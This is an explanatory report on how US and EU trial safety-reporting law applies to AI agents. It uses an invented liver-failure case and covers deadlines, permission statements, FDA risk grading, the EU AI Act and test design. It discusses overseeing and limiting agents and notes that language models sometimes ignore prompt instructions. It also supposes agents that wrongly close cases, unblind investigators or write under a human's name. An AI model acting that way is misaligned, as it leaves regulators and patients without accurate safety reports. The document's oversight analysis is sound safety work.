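# Regulatory and human-oversight requirements for AI agents in clinical trial safety reporting

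## How trial safety reporting works and where an agent would enter it

In clinical trial safety reporting, the people who run a drug trial find harms to participants, judge whether the drug caused them, and report certain serious ones to regulators, ethics committees and the other doctors giving the same drug. The law sets most of the deadlines, and the most serious cases must be reported within seven days. Nearly all of the work is reading and writing documents such as hospital notes, report forms, records in a company safety database and a structured file for the regulator. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out several steps towards a goal and act on other systems, can read and write these documents and could in principle send the final report too.

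Most of the legal duties fall on the sponsor (the company or institution legally responsible for the trial) and the investigator (the clinician responsible for it at one site). The American and European provisions on safety reporting do not mention AI, so we have to infer their requirements for an agent from the duties they place on the sponsor or investigator it serves.

In the United States, the main provision is section 312.32 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *IND safety reporting*, text of July 2026). An investigational new drug application (IND) is the filing under which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a sponsor give an unapproved drug to people. The European Union's equivalent is *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), mainly Articles 41 to 43 and Annex III. Both are binding law. They draw on E2A, a 1994 guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation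 (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. E2A set out shared definitions and the seven- and fifteen-day reporting periods, but it is guidance. The two documents on safety reporting that the FDA issued in December 2025, one for sponsors and one for investigators, are also guidance and bind neither the FDA nor the public, according to the Federal Register notices (2025).

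### From the hospital note to the sponsor

In this invented case, a 54-year-old woman is taking part in a double-blind trial of a new tablet for psoriasis, so neither she nor her doctors know whether she is getting the drug or a placebo. The trial runs under an IND and has sites in Ohio and Spain. She attends the Ohio site. On Saturday 17 October 2026 she arrives at that site's hospital jaundiced and confused, and the hospital admits her with liver failure. The doctor on duty, who is not involved in the trial, writes in the clinical note that she is in immediate danger of dying. The drug's reference safety information, which is the sponsor's list of expected reactions, lists raised liver enzymes and nothing worse.

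An adverse event is any harmful or unwanted medical occurrence in a participant, whether or not the drug caused it, so no one has to explain the cause at this stage. Her liver failure counts, and so would a broken wrist.

An adverse event is serious if it meets a criterion in the law. Section 312.32 lists death, a threat to life, admission to hospital or a longer stay there, lasting incapacity, and birth defects. It also includes "important medical events" that may call for treatment to prevent one of those outcomes, which leaves room for medical judgement. Article 2 of the European regulation, as given on EUR-Lex, covers the listed outcomes but not that last category. The woman's case meets two of the criteria, hospital admission and threat to life. The American text defines "life-threatening" narrowly. The patient must be at immediate risk of death from the event as it happened, so a mild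 hepatitis does not count even if a more severe form could have killed her. The definition matters because it separates the seven-day cases from the fifteen-day ones.

The investigator does not work at weekends and opens the note at nine on Monday morning. Under section 312.64(b) of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Investigator reports* (2011), she must "immediately" report any serious adverse event to the sponsor, whether or not she thinks the drug caused it. She must also assess whether there is a reasonable possibility that it did, as the ethics-review company WCG explains in *How Should Sponsors, Investigators, and IRBs Navigate the FDA's Updated IND Safety Reporting Guidance?*. The regulation does not define "immediately" in hours or days. According to OncoDaily's *FDA Final Guidances on Clinical Trial Safety Reporting*, the FDA reads it as meaning as soon as feasible once the investigator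 has recognised the event as serious and has relevant information, and expects protocols to allow no more than one calendar day as a rule. The National Cancer Institute, a sponsor within the US government, is stricter about both the deadline and who signs the report. Its Office of Sponsor and Regulatory Oversight counts 24 hours from awareness and wants the form signed by the licensed physician who assessed the event.

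At the Spanish site, Article 41 would require the investigator to report the event within 24 hours of "obtaining knowledge" of it, unless the protocol exempts that kind of event from immediate reporting. Under both systems, the reporting period starts when the investigator learns of the event, so in this case most of Saturday and all of Sunday fall outside any deadline. It is unclear from either text whether an agent's reading of the note on Saturday night would count as knowledge.

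### Serious, unexpected, suspected

The investigator's form reaches the sponsor on Monday afternoon. A safety physician, the sponsor's doctor for assessing reported events (many companies use the title medical monitor), decides whether the event is serious, whether it is unexpected, and whether it is suspected, meaning there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. An event that meets all three criteria is a suspected unexpected serious adverse reaction (SUSAR), and the sponsor must send an expedited safety report, called an IND safety report in the United States. If the event fails any one criterion, the sponsor generally doesn't have to send one. For example, a hip broken on an icy step is serious and unexpected, but nothing suggests that the tablet caused it. An unexpected itchy rash may well come from the tablet, but it is not serious.

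Under section 312.32, an event is serious if either the investigator or the sponsor considers it serious, so a sponsor cannot overrule an investigator who does.

Expectedness is easy to misjudge because it depends on the exact wording and date of the safety information. Section 312.32 treats an event as unexpected if the investigator's brochure, the trial doctors' handbook on the drug, does not list it at the specificity or severity observed. In the regulation's own example, which is close to the invented case, death of liver tissue is unexpected if the brochure mentions only raised enzymes or hepatitis. A warning that drugs of the same class have damaged livers does not make the event expected unless the brochure ties the damage to this drug. Under Annex III of *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014*, expectedness is judged against the version of the reference safety information in force when the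 reaction occurred. If the sponsor adds liver failure to the list on 20 October, the case of 17 October remains unexpected.

Suspicion is the hardest of the three. "Reasonable possibility" in the American text means that there is evidence to suggest a causal relationship, and section 312.32 gives three examples of such evidence:

- a single case of an event that is uncommon and strongly associated with drugs, such as angioedema, hepatic injury or Stevens-Johnson syndrome (a severe skin reaction);
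- one or more cases of an event not usually linked to drugs but rare in the people taking this one, such as a ruptured tendon;
- an analysis of the trial as a whole which shows that some event occurs more often on the drug than in a control group.

Hepatic injury is on that list, so the woman's case can qualify on its own. The safety physician would still want to know whether she had viral hepatitis, drank alcohol or took paracetamol.

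The European and US rules differ when the investigator and the sponsor's safety physician disagree about causality. Suppose the investigator attributes a patient's illness to the tablet and the safety physician attributes it to a virus. Annex III forbids the sponsor to downgrade the investigator's causality assessment and requires the report to include both opinions. Under section 312.32, the duty to report depends on what the sponsor determines. The sponsor could therefore report the case in Europe but not in the United States and comply with both laws.

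The protocol can also affect whether an event needs expedited reporting. In a trial of a cirrhosis treatment, liver failure might be a study endpoint, one of the outcomes being measured. Section 312.32 ordinarily excludes endpoints from expedited reporting unless there is evidence that the drug caused the event. Under Annex III, the sponsor lists in the protocol the serious events it will treat as part of the disease. The same hospital note can therefore be urgent in one trial and routine in another, and a reader cannot tell which from the note alone.

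### Which event starts each clock

Deadlines of seven and fifteen days recur throughout, but they start at different points. In the table, the sponsor receives the case on Monday 19 October, and its safety physician decides on Thursday 22 October that it qualifies.

| Duty | What starts the clock | Limit | The liver-failure case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator to sponsor, US | The investigator recognises the event as serious and has relevant information | "Immediately"; under FDA guidance, generally one calendar day | Tuesday 20 October |
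| Investigator to sponsor, EU | The investigator obtains knowledge of the event | 24 hours | Tuesday 20 October, had she been at the Spanish site |
| Sponsor to FDA, fatal or life-threatening | The sponsor first receives the information | 7 calendar days | Monday 26 October |
| Sponsor to FDA and all participating investigators, full IND safety report | The sponsor determines that the case qualifies | 15 calendar days | Friday 6 November |
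| Sponsor to the EU database, fatal or life-threatening | The sponsor becomes aware of the reaction | 7 days, then 8 more to complete the report | Monday 26 October, then Tuesday 3 November |
| Sponsor to the EU database, other SUSARs | The sponsor becomes aware of the reaction | 15 days | Does not apply |

A sponsor with at least one trial site in the EU must report all of the trial's SUSARs to the EU database, wherever they happened. The seven-day deadline therefore applies even though the participant fell ill in Ohio.

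In the United States, the seven-day period starts when the sponsor first receives the information, so it includes the time spent deciding whether the case qualifies. If the safety physician takes three days to decide, four remain. The fifteen-day period starts only once the sponsor has decided that the case qualifies, though section 312.32 also requires prompt review of safety information, which should discourage sponsors from delaying the decision. E2A's seven days start later than the US seven days, when the sponsor first knows that a case qualifies, so a company that programmed its deadlines from E2A alone would sometimes report late in the United States.

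European law defines the start of the reporting clock in two ways. Article 42 counts from when the sponsor "became aware" of the reaction, while Annex III counts from when the sponsor has received the minimum information for a report: two trial numbers, a coded participant, an identifiable reporter, the reaction, the suspect drug and a causality assessment. If the investigator's form arrives with the causality box empty, the annex might be read literally to mean that the clock has not started. A cautious sponsor would still count from the day the form arrived and telephone the investigator, whom the annex requires it to consult anyway.

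Sponsors must also report relevant new information after the first report. Suppose that on 29 October the laboratory rules out every common hepatitis virus. Under Annex III, significant new information of this kind starts a new fifteen-day period for filing a follow-up report. Section 312.32 requires sponsors to submit follow-up information as soon as it is available. Under the same section, a sponsor that first decides a case is not reportable and later changes its mind has fifteen calendar days from the new determination to report it.

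Before sending the European report, the sponsor has to find out what the woman was taking. Annex III requires it to break the blind for her alone. The investigators, trial managers and statisticians who will analyse the data stay blinded. Only people involved in safety reporting, ongoing safety evaluation or the data monitoring committee may see the unblinded information.

### Who else learns of the case

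In the United States, the sponsor sends the report to the FDA and to every investigator it supplies with the drug under any of its INDs. The report also goes to the ethics committee, called the institutional review board (IRB). The National Institutes of Health (NIH) used to tell its investigators to forward only those IND safety reports that revealed an unanticipated problem for their own study or might affect a participant's willingness to take part. That changed recently, after NIH asked the FDA and was told that every IND safety report is an unanticipated problem. NIH's *Guidance on submitting IND safety reports to the IRB* now requires investigators to forward all of them. WCG gives submitters five calendar days. The sponsor may send the report for the investigator if the two have documented the arrangement. In the European Union, the sponsor files the report once, in the European Medicines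 Agency's database, and the agency forwards it to the member states concerned. An ethics committee takes part in the assessment where national law provides for it.

The data monitoring committee is a group of outside clinicians and statisticians who review the accumulating results, usually by treatment group, and advise the sponsor whether to continue. Neither section 312.32 nor Annex III sets a deadline for telling the committee about a single case. The committee is useful because it can compare groups. People with psoriasis have more heart attacks than the general population, so one heart attack in this trial would prove little. If 11 of 400 participants on the tablet had heart attacks, compared with 3 of 400 on placebo, section 312.32 would require a report based on the aggregate analysis, even though none of the 14 cases qualified alone. The same section requires a report when a serious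 suspected reaction becomes more frequent, to a clinically important degree, than the protocol or brochure states. Such comparisons tend to need unblinded data. According to the Federal Register, the FDA revised its advice on aggregate analyses in the final guidance for sponsors to reduce that need.

Single cases also feed the annual reports. Section 312.33, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), calls for a summary of the most frequent and most serious adverse experiences by body system, a summary of the year's IND safety reports, and lists of the participants who died and of those who dropped out in association with an adverse experience. The liver failure would go into both summaries, and the woman would go on the list of deaths if she died. Article 43 of the European regulation requires a yearly report on each investigational drug, containing only aggregate and anonymised data. That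 report uses the version of the reference safety information in force at the start of the reporting period, whereas an individual SUSAR is assessed against the version in force on the day it occurred. Software that always fetches the latest version will use the wrong version for both once the information changes.

### The electronic file, and how marketed drugs differ

Until recently, sponsors sent IND safety reports as PDF files for people to read, within a larger electronic dossier, a practice the FDA called "inefficient and labor intensive" (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA shifts IND safety reporting over to FAERS in finalized guidance*). Since 1 April 2026, the FDA has required commercial IND sponsors to send individual cases as structured data in the E2B(R3) format, another ICH standard. Sponsors send the files from their databases through the agency's electronic gateway to the Adverse Event Monitoring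 System (AEMS), which replaced FAERS. Sponsors without the necessary software can enter cases in a web form instead. The requirement covers reports of serious and unexpected suspected adverse reactions, while pooled analyses and laboratory findings still need a written narrative. A sponsor may also agree in advance on a different format or frequency with the director of the FDA's review division, and a live feed of safety data would probably have to rely on that provision.

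This change matters for agents because a program that can fill in the fields and has credentials for the gateway could file a report with no further human step. That was much less natural when the report was a PDF in a dossier.

AEMS also receives reports on drugs already on sale. The FDA has accepted those reports in the E2B(R3) format since January 2024 and has required the format for reports sent through the gateway since 1 October 2026. They differ from trial reports in where the information comes from and in the legal test for reporting. A report on a marketed drug typically starts with a patient or doctor who contacts the company unprompted, often with much of the information missing. Other reports come from patient support programmes, market research or digital platforms. There is no protocol, control group or blind to protect, and the company usually cannot open the patient's chart.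 Section 314.80, which governs most marketed drugs in the United States, requires a report within fifteen calendar days of an unprompted account of a serious and unexpected event, whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it. It has no seven-day category. A trial of a drug already on the market can fall under both sets of rules.

Much of the guidance on AI in drug safety was written with marketed drugs in mind, where the usual task is to sort a large number of reports. Some of it, such as advice on extracting facts from free text, also applies to trials. Advice on when a machine may set a case aside applies less well, because in a trial other participants are still taking the drug and the investigator can answer questions.

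### Where an agent could step in

The following list is inferred from the path of the liver-failure case; no regulation lays it out. Each step falls under a duty of either the investigator or the sponsor.

1. Finding the event. An agent with access to the hospital's records could pick out the Saturday note, or the blood results before it, and alert the investigator that night. This is work on the investigator's side. A false alarm costs her a few minutes, and a miss may leave the event unreported, since no form exists for anyone downstream to check.
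2. Coding it. Safety databases store events as terms from MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary. An agent could propose "acute hepatic failure" and compare it with the right version of the reference safety information. If it chose "hepatic enzyme increased", the event would match the brochure, look expected, and drop out of expedited reporting. The wrong term would also distort every later aggregate analysis.
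3. Querying the site. The sponsor needs the bilirubin values, the virus tests, a list of other medicines and perhaps the missing causality opinion. An agent could write these questions and send them. If it also has access to the treatment allocation, a carelessly worded question could tell a blinded investigator what her patient was taking.
4. Drafting the narrative. The agent would assemble the account of the case and fill in the E2B(R3) fields. For the American report it would also search for earlier IND safety reports of similar reactions, which section 312.32 requires the sponsor to identify and analyse.
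5. Proposing causality. The agent could set out the evidence for and against the tablet and suggest an answer. Section 312.64(b) asks for the investigator's assessment and section 312.32 for the sponsor's determination, so a suggestion could inform either of them, but neither provision offers it as a substitute.
6. Submitting. The agent could send the file to AEMS and to the European database, and the report to the participating investigators and the IRB.

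A drafting tool and an agent that acts may use the same model and write the same text, but they differ in what happens if no person takes further action. Suppose the safety physician falls ill on Friday 23 October. A drafting tool leaves the finished report in a queue, and by Monday evening the sponsor has missed its deadline. An agent that has permission to submit reports would file it on time, even if it named the wrong drug or patient. By then the FDA, the European Medicines Agency and investigators at every site may have received the error. A follow-up report can correct it, but nobody can be sure who has already acted on it.

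Software can act at steps other than submission. When an agent queries the site, the investigator reads the question, may revise her causality assessment in response, and enters her answer in the trial's records. An agent also acts when it closes a case as "not serious", even though it sends no message. Many products will probably draft at some of the six steps and act at others, so a sponsor can learn more from a product's permissions at each step than from its label.

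## Defining the agent's job and grading its risk

Before using such an agent in a trial, a sponsor should write down those permissions, the agent's purpose, the data it reads and what happens to its output. A regulator would probably ask for this statement first, since nobody can judge whether the testing or human review was good enough without knowing the agent's job. No regulation prescribes a form for the statement. The closest equivalent is the "context of use" in the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for drug companies. The FDA defines the term as the specific role and scope of an AI model in answering one question, and wants sponsors to describe what the model does, how they will use its output and whether they will also use other evidence. The draft deals with models that produce information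 and does not cover permission to send, close or submit anything, so adding those permissions is an inference from it.

### A permissions statement for the liver-failure trial

In the psoriasis trial, the agent would need separate accounts at the hospital and at the sponsor. The hospital controls the medical records and the sponsor controls the safety database, so a single account with access to both could copy details about the hospital's other patients into a drug company's files. The statement might give the agent's purpose as helping the investigator find adverse events in participants' records, and helping the safety physician assess and report them on time. The permissions could look like this:

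| Permission | What the agent may do | What it may not do | Who handles the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, at the site | Read notes, blood results and prescriptions of consenting participants | Open other patients' records | The investigator, or a named colleague at weekends |
| Read, at the sponsor | Read the case file, the protocol and every dated version of the reference safety information | See who is taking the tablet and who the placebo | The safety physician, through the draft |
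| Draft | Write the narrative, propose MedDRA terms, set out evidence for and against the tablet | Fill in either causality assessment | The safety physician, who edits or rejects the draft |
| Query | Send questions from an approved list, such as a request for virus tests | Write its own questions, or suggest an answer on causality | The investigator, who replies into the case file |
| Close a case | Recommend closure and give reasons | Mark a case "not serious" or merge it with another | The safety physician, who closes the case |
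| Submit | Check the format of the file | Hold credentials for the FDA gateway or the EU database | A named person, who sends the file |

The sponsor should enforce these limits through access rights. If the sponsor only tells the agent in a prompt not to submit reports, the agent can still submit them, and language models sometimes misread or ignore instructions. Blocking access to the randomisation list also prevents the agent from revealing a participant's treatment from that list, even in a badly worded question to the site.

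The statement also has to cover what happens when nobody acts. Suppose again that the safety physician falls ill on Friday 23 October, with the report due on Monday. If the draft is still unsigned on Saturday morning, the agent could message her deputy, and the sponsor could then meet the deadline without letting the agent file anything. The same applies at the hospital, where a flag raised at eleven on Saturday night is of little use unless someone on duty reads it.

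Sponsors apply the FDA's framework to one question at a time, and this agent answers several. Finding events, coding them and assessing causality would each need a separate context of use and risk grade. If a sponsor wrote a single statement for "the safety agent", it would have to apply the strictest grade to every task or grade the riskiest task too leniently.

### The FDA's seven steps

In step 1 of the FDA framework, the sponsor states the question the model will help to answer. The draft gives the example of an invented Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, although the data showed that some were at low risk. The sponsor now wants to let low-risk participants go home, so the question for the model is which participants are at low risk.

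Step 2 is to define the context of use. The model will predict each person's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and its output alone will determine who stays in hospital.

In step 3, the sponsor grades model risk by combining two ratings, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the decision compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how severe and how likely the harm from a wrong decision would be. Model risk rises with either rating. For Drug A, model risk is high because both ratings are high. Only the model's output informs the decision, and someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from treatment.

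In the draft's other example, a camera system checks the fill volume of vials of Drug B, an injectable. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer separately measures a sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

The FDA gives no formula or numerical thresholds and says the grading takes expert judgement. It adapted the method from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. In a footnote, the FDA says sponsors must rate the consequence of a decision without regard to how they use the model. Adding a human reviewer to a safety agent's workflow can therefore lower the influence rating but not the consequence rating.

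In step 4, the sponsor plans how to show that the model can be trusted in that context of use. The plan describes the model, the data behind it, its training and how the sponsor will test it on separate data. If a person works with the model, the FDA wants the sponsor to test the two together. The FDA may ask for very little detail on some low-risk models, and for everything on its list and more on high-risk ones.

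Parts of that list are hard to supply for an agent built on a commercial language model. The FDA asks, where applicable, for the model's parameters and pre-training dataset, which AI companies seldom give their customers. A sponsor could still explain how it obtained the model, what instructions and tools it added, and how the agent performed on the sponsor's own past cases. It is unclear whether the FDA would accept that for a high-risk use, so the question is worth raising with the agency early.

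The sponsor carries out the plan in step 5 and writes up the results in step 6, including any departures from the plan. Depending on what it agrees with the FDA, it either submits this report or keeps it for inspectors. In step 7, the sponsor decides whether the model is good enough. If it isn't, the sponsor can add other evidence so that it relies less on the model, test more rigorously or add development data, add further controls, or change the modelling approach. It can also narrow the context of use or give it up.

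### Three versions of the agent

The FDA has not published a grade for any trial safety agent, so this section applies the FDA's method to three versions of the agent. One highlights notes, one drafts reports, and one dismisses events without anyone reviewing them. All three help decide which events need an expedited report. A wrong decision could hide a fatal reaction while hundreds of other people keep taking the tablet. The consequence is therefore high for all three versions, which differ only in their influence on the decision.

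The highlighting version marks passages in hospital notes that the investigator also reads in full. If it fails to mark the word "jaundiced", she still sees it, so its influence is low and its risk is medium, as with the vials. That grade depends on her continuing to read everything. If she gets busy and starts opening only the notes with highlights, no one checks the notes the agent left unmarked, and the risk becomes high even though the software hasn't changed.

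The drafting version is harder to grade. It writes the narrative and proposes a term, and the safety physician decides whether to report. A draft that proposes "hepatic enzyme increased" would nudge her towards calling the event expected. If she has the hospital note open beside the draft, she can still catch a wrong term, so medium risk seems fair. If she sees only the draft, nearly all her evidence comes from the agent and the risk is high, even though a doctor signs every report. The permissions statement could deal with this by requiring the software to show the original note with every draft.

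The third version closes events as "not serious" or "not related" without showing them to anyone. Its influence and consequence are both high, as with Drug A, but it is worse in that its mistakes are harder to detect. If the Drug A model is wrong, a participant who falls ill at home will probably call an ambulance, and the sponsor will find out. When the agent wrongly closes a case, no query or report follows, and the mistake may stay hidden until someone compares the safety database with the hospital records. The FDA mentions that some risk assessment methods also account for how easily people can detect the harm.

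Sponsors might reasonably object that most events in a trial are colds and headaches, and that having a doctor look at each one wastes time. They could let the agent close only a short list of minor events and have a nurse check a random sample, as the manufacturer does with vials, but sampling gives less protection here. Vials from one batch tend to go wrong together, so checking a few is a good way to assess the rest. A nurse who checks 50 genuine colds learns almost nothing about whether the agent has closed a single liver failure as "fatigue".

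Model influence also takes no account of what an agent can do by itself, because it measures only how far people rely on an output. If an agent sends the site a question that reveals who is on placebo, the message does harm even if no one bases a decision on it. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with a scheme that fits this problem better. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the scheme is based on how independently a device acts and how consequential a wrong output would be. It has no legal force in drug trials, but a sponsor could still consider how independently an agent acts when setting its permissions.

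### When case handling stops being merely operational

The FDA draft excludes AI that companies use for "operational efficiencies", such as internal workflows, resource allocation and drafting a regulatory submission, but only if the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. An agent that drafts safety reports is therefore not necessarily exempt.

Two other passages count against the vendor's reading. The FDA defines regulatory decision-making to include actions that sponsors take to comply with its rules, and gives INDs as an example. It also lists processing adverse event information on marketed drugs among the uses that support regulatory decisions. It would be strange to include that work for approved drugs but exclude it for unapproved ones. Still, the draft mentions only marketed drugs there, so applying it to trial cases is an inference,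 though a strong one.

As a practical test, the agent's work is more than operational if an unnoticed mistake by the agent could affect whether regulators and investigators hear of an event, how soon they hear, or what they conclude about the drug.

Assigning cases to the reviewer with the shortest queue is an operational task. Sorting cases by apparent seriousness is not operational, because a life-threatening case ranked too low could wait for most of its seven-day reporting period. Copying a finished report into E2B(R3) fields is operational as long as the software changes nothing and someone can compare the two versions. Writing the narrative is not operational, because omissions can affect how readers judge causation. For example, if the agent leaves out a patient's negative virus tests, the study drug looks less likely to have caused her liver failure.

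An agent that merges duplicate reports could mistake two patients for one, for example if two men of the same age at one site had heart attacks in the same week. That would erase a case and distort the comparison between treatment groups. If the Spanish site wrote "insuficiencia hepática" (liver failure) and the agent translated it as "abnormal liver tests", the error would do the same damage as a wrong MedDRA term. The FDA encourages sponsors to ask if they are unsure whether a task is just housekeeping or could affect safety data.

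### What force the guidance has

In June 2026 the FDA still labelled the document a draft and "not for implementation", and no final version appears to have followed. The comment period closed in April 2025 (Henderson, 2026, *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*). Even a final version would contain only recommendations. The trial safety rules bind the sponsor either way, so the framework mainly helps sponsors prepare for questions an inspector could ask today.

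It is hard to predict when the FDA will finish its 2025 draft guidance. By July 2026, the commissioner who had championed AI and the agency's chief AI officer had both left. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported doubts about who was leading the work, although the acting commissioner called AI a top priority. The same month, the FDA's drug centre added guidance on software assurance for AI systems in clinical investigations to its plans for the year, according to *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026). That guidance could suit a safety agent better than the 2025 draft, but the plan does not commit the centre to publishing it. Searches for either document may also need the term "super intelligence", which the FDA (2026) now uses for AI under an executive order.

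The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) 2024 reflection paper on AI in the life cycle of medicines isn't binding either. Its main addition is a distinction between uses that carry a high risk for patients and uses that have a high impact on regulatory decisions. The agent that dismisses events would fall into both categories. A tool that only tidies the tables in an annual safety report might affect a regulator's conclusions without putting any participant at immediate risk. The EMA also makes the company responsible for ensuring that its models and data are fit for purpose, so a sponsor could not pass that responsibility to its software supplier.

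In January 2026 the EMA and FDA agreed on ten principles, which the EMA published as *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). They include a clear context of use and oversight in proportion to risk. The FDA's draft concentrates on the model, but the principles call for assessing the complete system, including how people interact with it. For an agent, that would include its tools, its permissions and the screen on which the doctor reads its drafts. The principles are non-binding. They also contain no thresholds, so a sponsor could follow all ten and still not know how many missed events would be too many.

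*Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) is more specific to drug safety. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) brought together experts from regulators, companies and universities to write it. Its risk-based approach also has a model risk matrix, and includes steps after the initial grade for detecting problems, reducing the risk, and reviewing and documenting the approach. These later steps suit an agent like the highlighting version, whose risk can rise when its users change their habits. The report also works through cases close to the agent's tasks, such as extracting data from case reports with a language model and assessing causality. It has no legal force, and according to its disclaimer, the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of their institutions.

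### Whether the EU AI Act treats the agent as high-risk

Unlike these documents, the EU AI Act is binding law. It requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. A safety agent that only finds, drafts and files reports is probably not high-risk under the Act.

An AI system can be high-risk under product safety law if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which is unrelated to the Annex III on trial safety reporting. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of listed uses, including marking exams, sorting job applications and scoring people for credit. Trial safety reporting is not on the list. The nearest entry covers the triage of emergency patients, which an agent that sorts reports for a drug company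 does not do.

Product safety law could still apply if the agent counts as a medical device, which depends largely on the purpose its maker states. Software that flags a note to the sponsor's staff as a possible reportable event serves a reporting duty. But if it warns a doctor that her patient's liver is failing and advises her to stop the drug, it is helping to treat the patient. European device law would probably class such software as a device that needs an outside assessment, which would make it high-risk under the AI Act. The permissions statement therefore has legal consequences, and a sponsor should be careful about adding medical advice to an agent it bought for reporting.

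A sponsor would be unwise to depend on the Act's research exemption, and would gain little from it for an agent that isn't high-risk. Article 2(6), in the text given by ETO AGORA, exempts AI systems built specifically and solely for scientific research and development. A clinical trial is scientific research, so a sponsor could fairly claim the exemption for an agent built for one trial and used nowhere else. The counterargument is that safety reporting is a legal duty to protect participants, which the sponsor would have to carry out even if it learned nothing from the reports. The claim is much weaker for a commercial product that also handles marketed drugs, because research is then not its sole purpose. Recital 25, as quoted by the AI Act Explorer, keeps other AI systems under the Act even when researchers use them.

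An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). European Parliament Research reports that the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026. One requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. An agent that writes to the Spanish investigator under a safety associate's name would be a problem under this rule, even though it isn't high-risk.

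### Consulting regulators early

The FDA strongly encourages sponsors to discuss the risk grade and the testing plan with it before carrying out the plan. At a minimum, the sponsor should bring the question, the context of use, the risk grade and the proposed tests. For an agent in the psoriasis trial, the natural route is a formal meeting under the trial's IND, or a pre-IND meeting if the trial has not started. FDA's *Recently Issued Guidance Documents* lists new August 2026 guidance on these meetings.

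The Emerging Drug Safety Technology Program is for AI used on drugs already on sale, and the FDA states that the programme does not give advice on complying with safety reporting rules. A company therefore could not use it to ask whether the agent may close a trial case, although discussing how AI handles reports on its marketed drugs might help it design the trial agent.

The Center for Clinical Trial Innovation also takes questions about AI in trial designs, which could matter if the agent were part of a new way of monitoring participants. A company that wants the FDA to qualify an AI tool for use across many trials can approach ISTAND, a pilot programme for new drug development tools. For general questions, the FDA's drug centre gives a contact address on its page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*.

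In Europe, the EMA offers formal scientific advice, and informal meetings through its Innovation Task Force. National authorities authorise the trials, so the sponsor should also ask the Spanish regulator about the agent at the Spanish site. Giving every authority the same permissions statement would help. If the FDA advised on an agent that only drafts and the Spanish regulator on one that also sends queries, the sponsor would not have advice from both on the system it eventually used.

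## Testing the agent before it handles a live trial

A permissions statement limits what the agent can do, but the sponsor still has to find out how often it is wrong. Safety reporting laws don't prescribe a test for an AI agent or set a pass mark. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance and the CIOMS report both explain how to design a test, but neither specifies a passing score. To test the agent, the sponsor chooses representative records, has clinicians decide what each record shows, and sets its limits for acceptable performance before seeing any results. It then tests each task, followed by the whole chain, and runs the agent for a while alongside the existing process without anyone relying on its output.

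### Choosing the records

The test records should resemble the ones the agent will read. For the psoriasis trial, these are hospital notes, discharge letters and blood results from Ohio and Spain, most of them about days when nothing serious happened. Reports from the sponsor's safety database are easier to obtain, but they cover only events that somebody recognised, so an agent tested on them alone could score well and still miss every event that people miss.

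The FDA wants test data to be independent of development data, and suggests taking them from a different trial or health system. This also applies to an agent built on a commercial model, because rewording its prompt is a form of development. If staff change the prompt after seeing which test notes the agent missed, those notes are no longer independent, and staff need new ones for the next test.

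Serious events are rare, so a random sample contains few, and sponsors will want to add records known to contain one. CIOMS warns that this can make the agent look better than it is. If staff find the extra records by searching for "liver failure", they leave out notes that describe it in other words, which an agent is most likely to miss. Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025), in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, list a lack of difficult true cases among the main pitfalls of such tests. One solution is to test the agent on two sets of records. An unselected sample would show how many false alarms to expect, and a set of confirmed serious events would show how many the agent misses. Staff would find these confirmed events through admissions, deaths and blood results as well as keywords.

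### Deciding what the records show

The reference standard is the set of answers against which the sponsor marks the agent. Ideally, two clinicians read each note without seeing the agent's output or each other's answers, and a third settles any disagreement. CIOMS recommends a written guideline for them. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of an agent at Boston hospitals. A physician and a research coordinator labeled small batches of notes, revising their guideline after each batch, until their agreement score passed 0.70 for every type of event, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

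Clinicians also miss adverse events. Bejan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *irAE-GPT*, reviewed 261 apparent false alarms from their system and found that 22 were real events that the human reviewers had overlooked. A sponsor should therefore send cases where the agent and the clinicians disagree back to the clinicians. Rechecking only those cases would correct clinicians' errors that had been counted against the agent, but it would never find events that both had missed. Rereading a random sample of the notes on which they agreed would help find those events.

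### Separate limits for misses and false alarms

Suppose the test contains 10,000 notes, of which 200 describe a serious event. The agent flags 95% of those 200 notes (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90% of the other notes unflagged (its specificity).

| | Serious event | No serious event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent flags the note | 190 | 980 | 1,170 |
| Agent does not flag it | 10 | 8,820 | 8,830 |
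| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 1,170 flags are correct, a precision (positive predictive value) of about 16%. Precision is low because there are 49 notes without a serious event for every note with one, so even a modest false-positive rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

Precision also depends on the share of notes that describe a serious event. If the sponsor tested the same agent on 200 notes with a serious event and 200 without, it would raise 20 false alarms and about 90% of its flags would be right, but its precision in the hospital would still be 16%.

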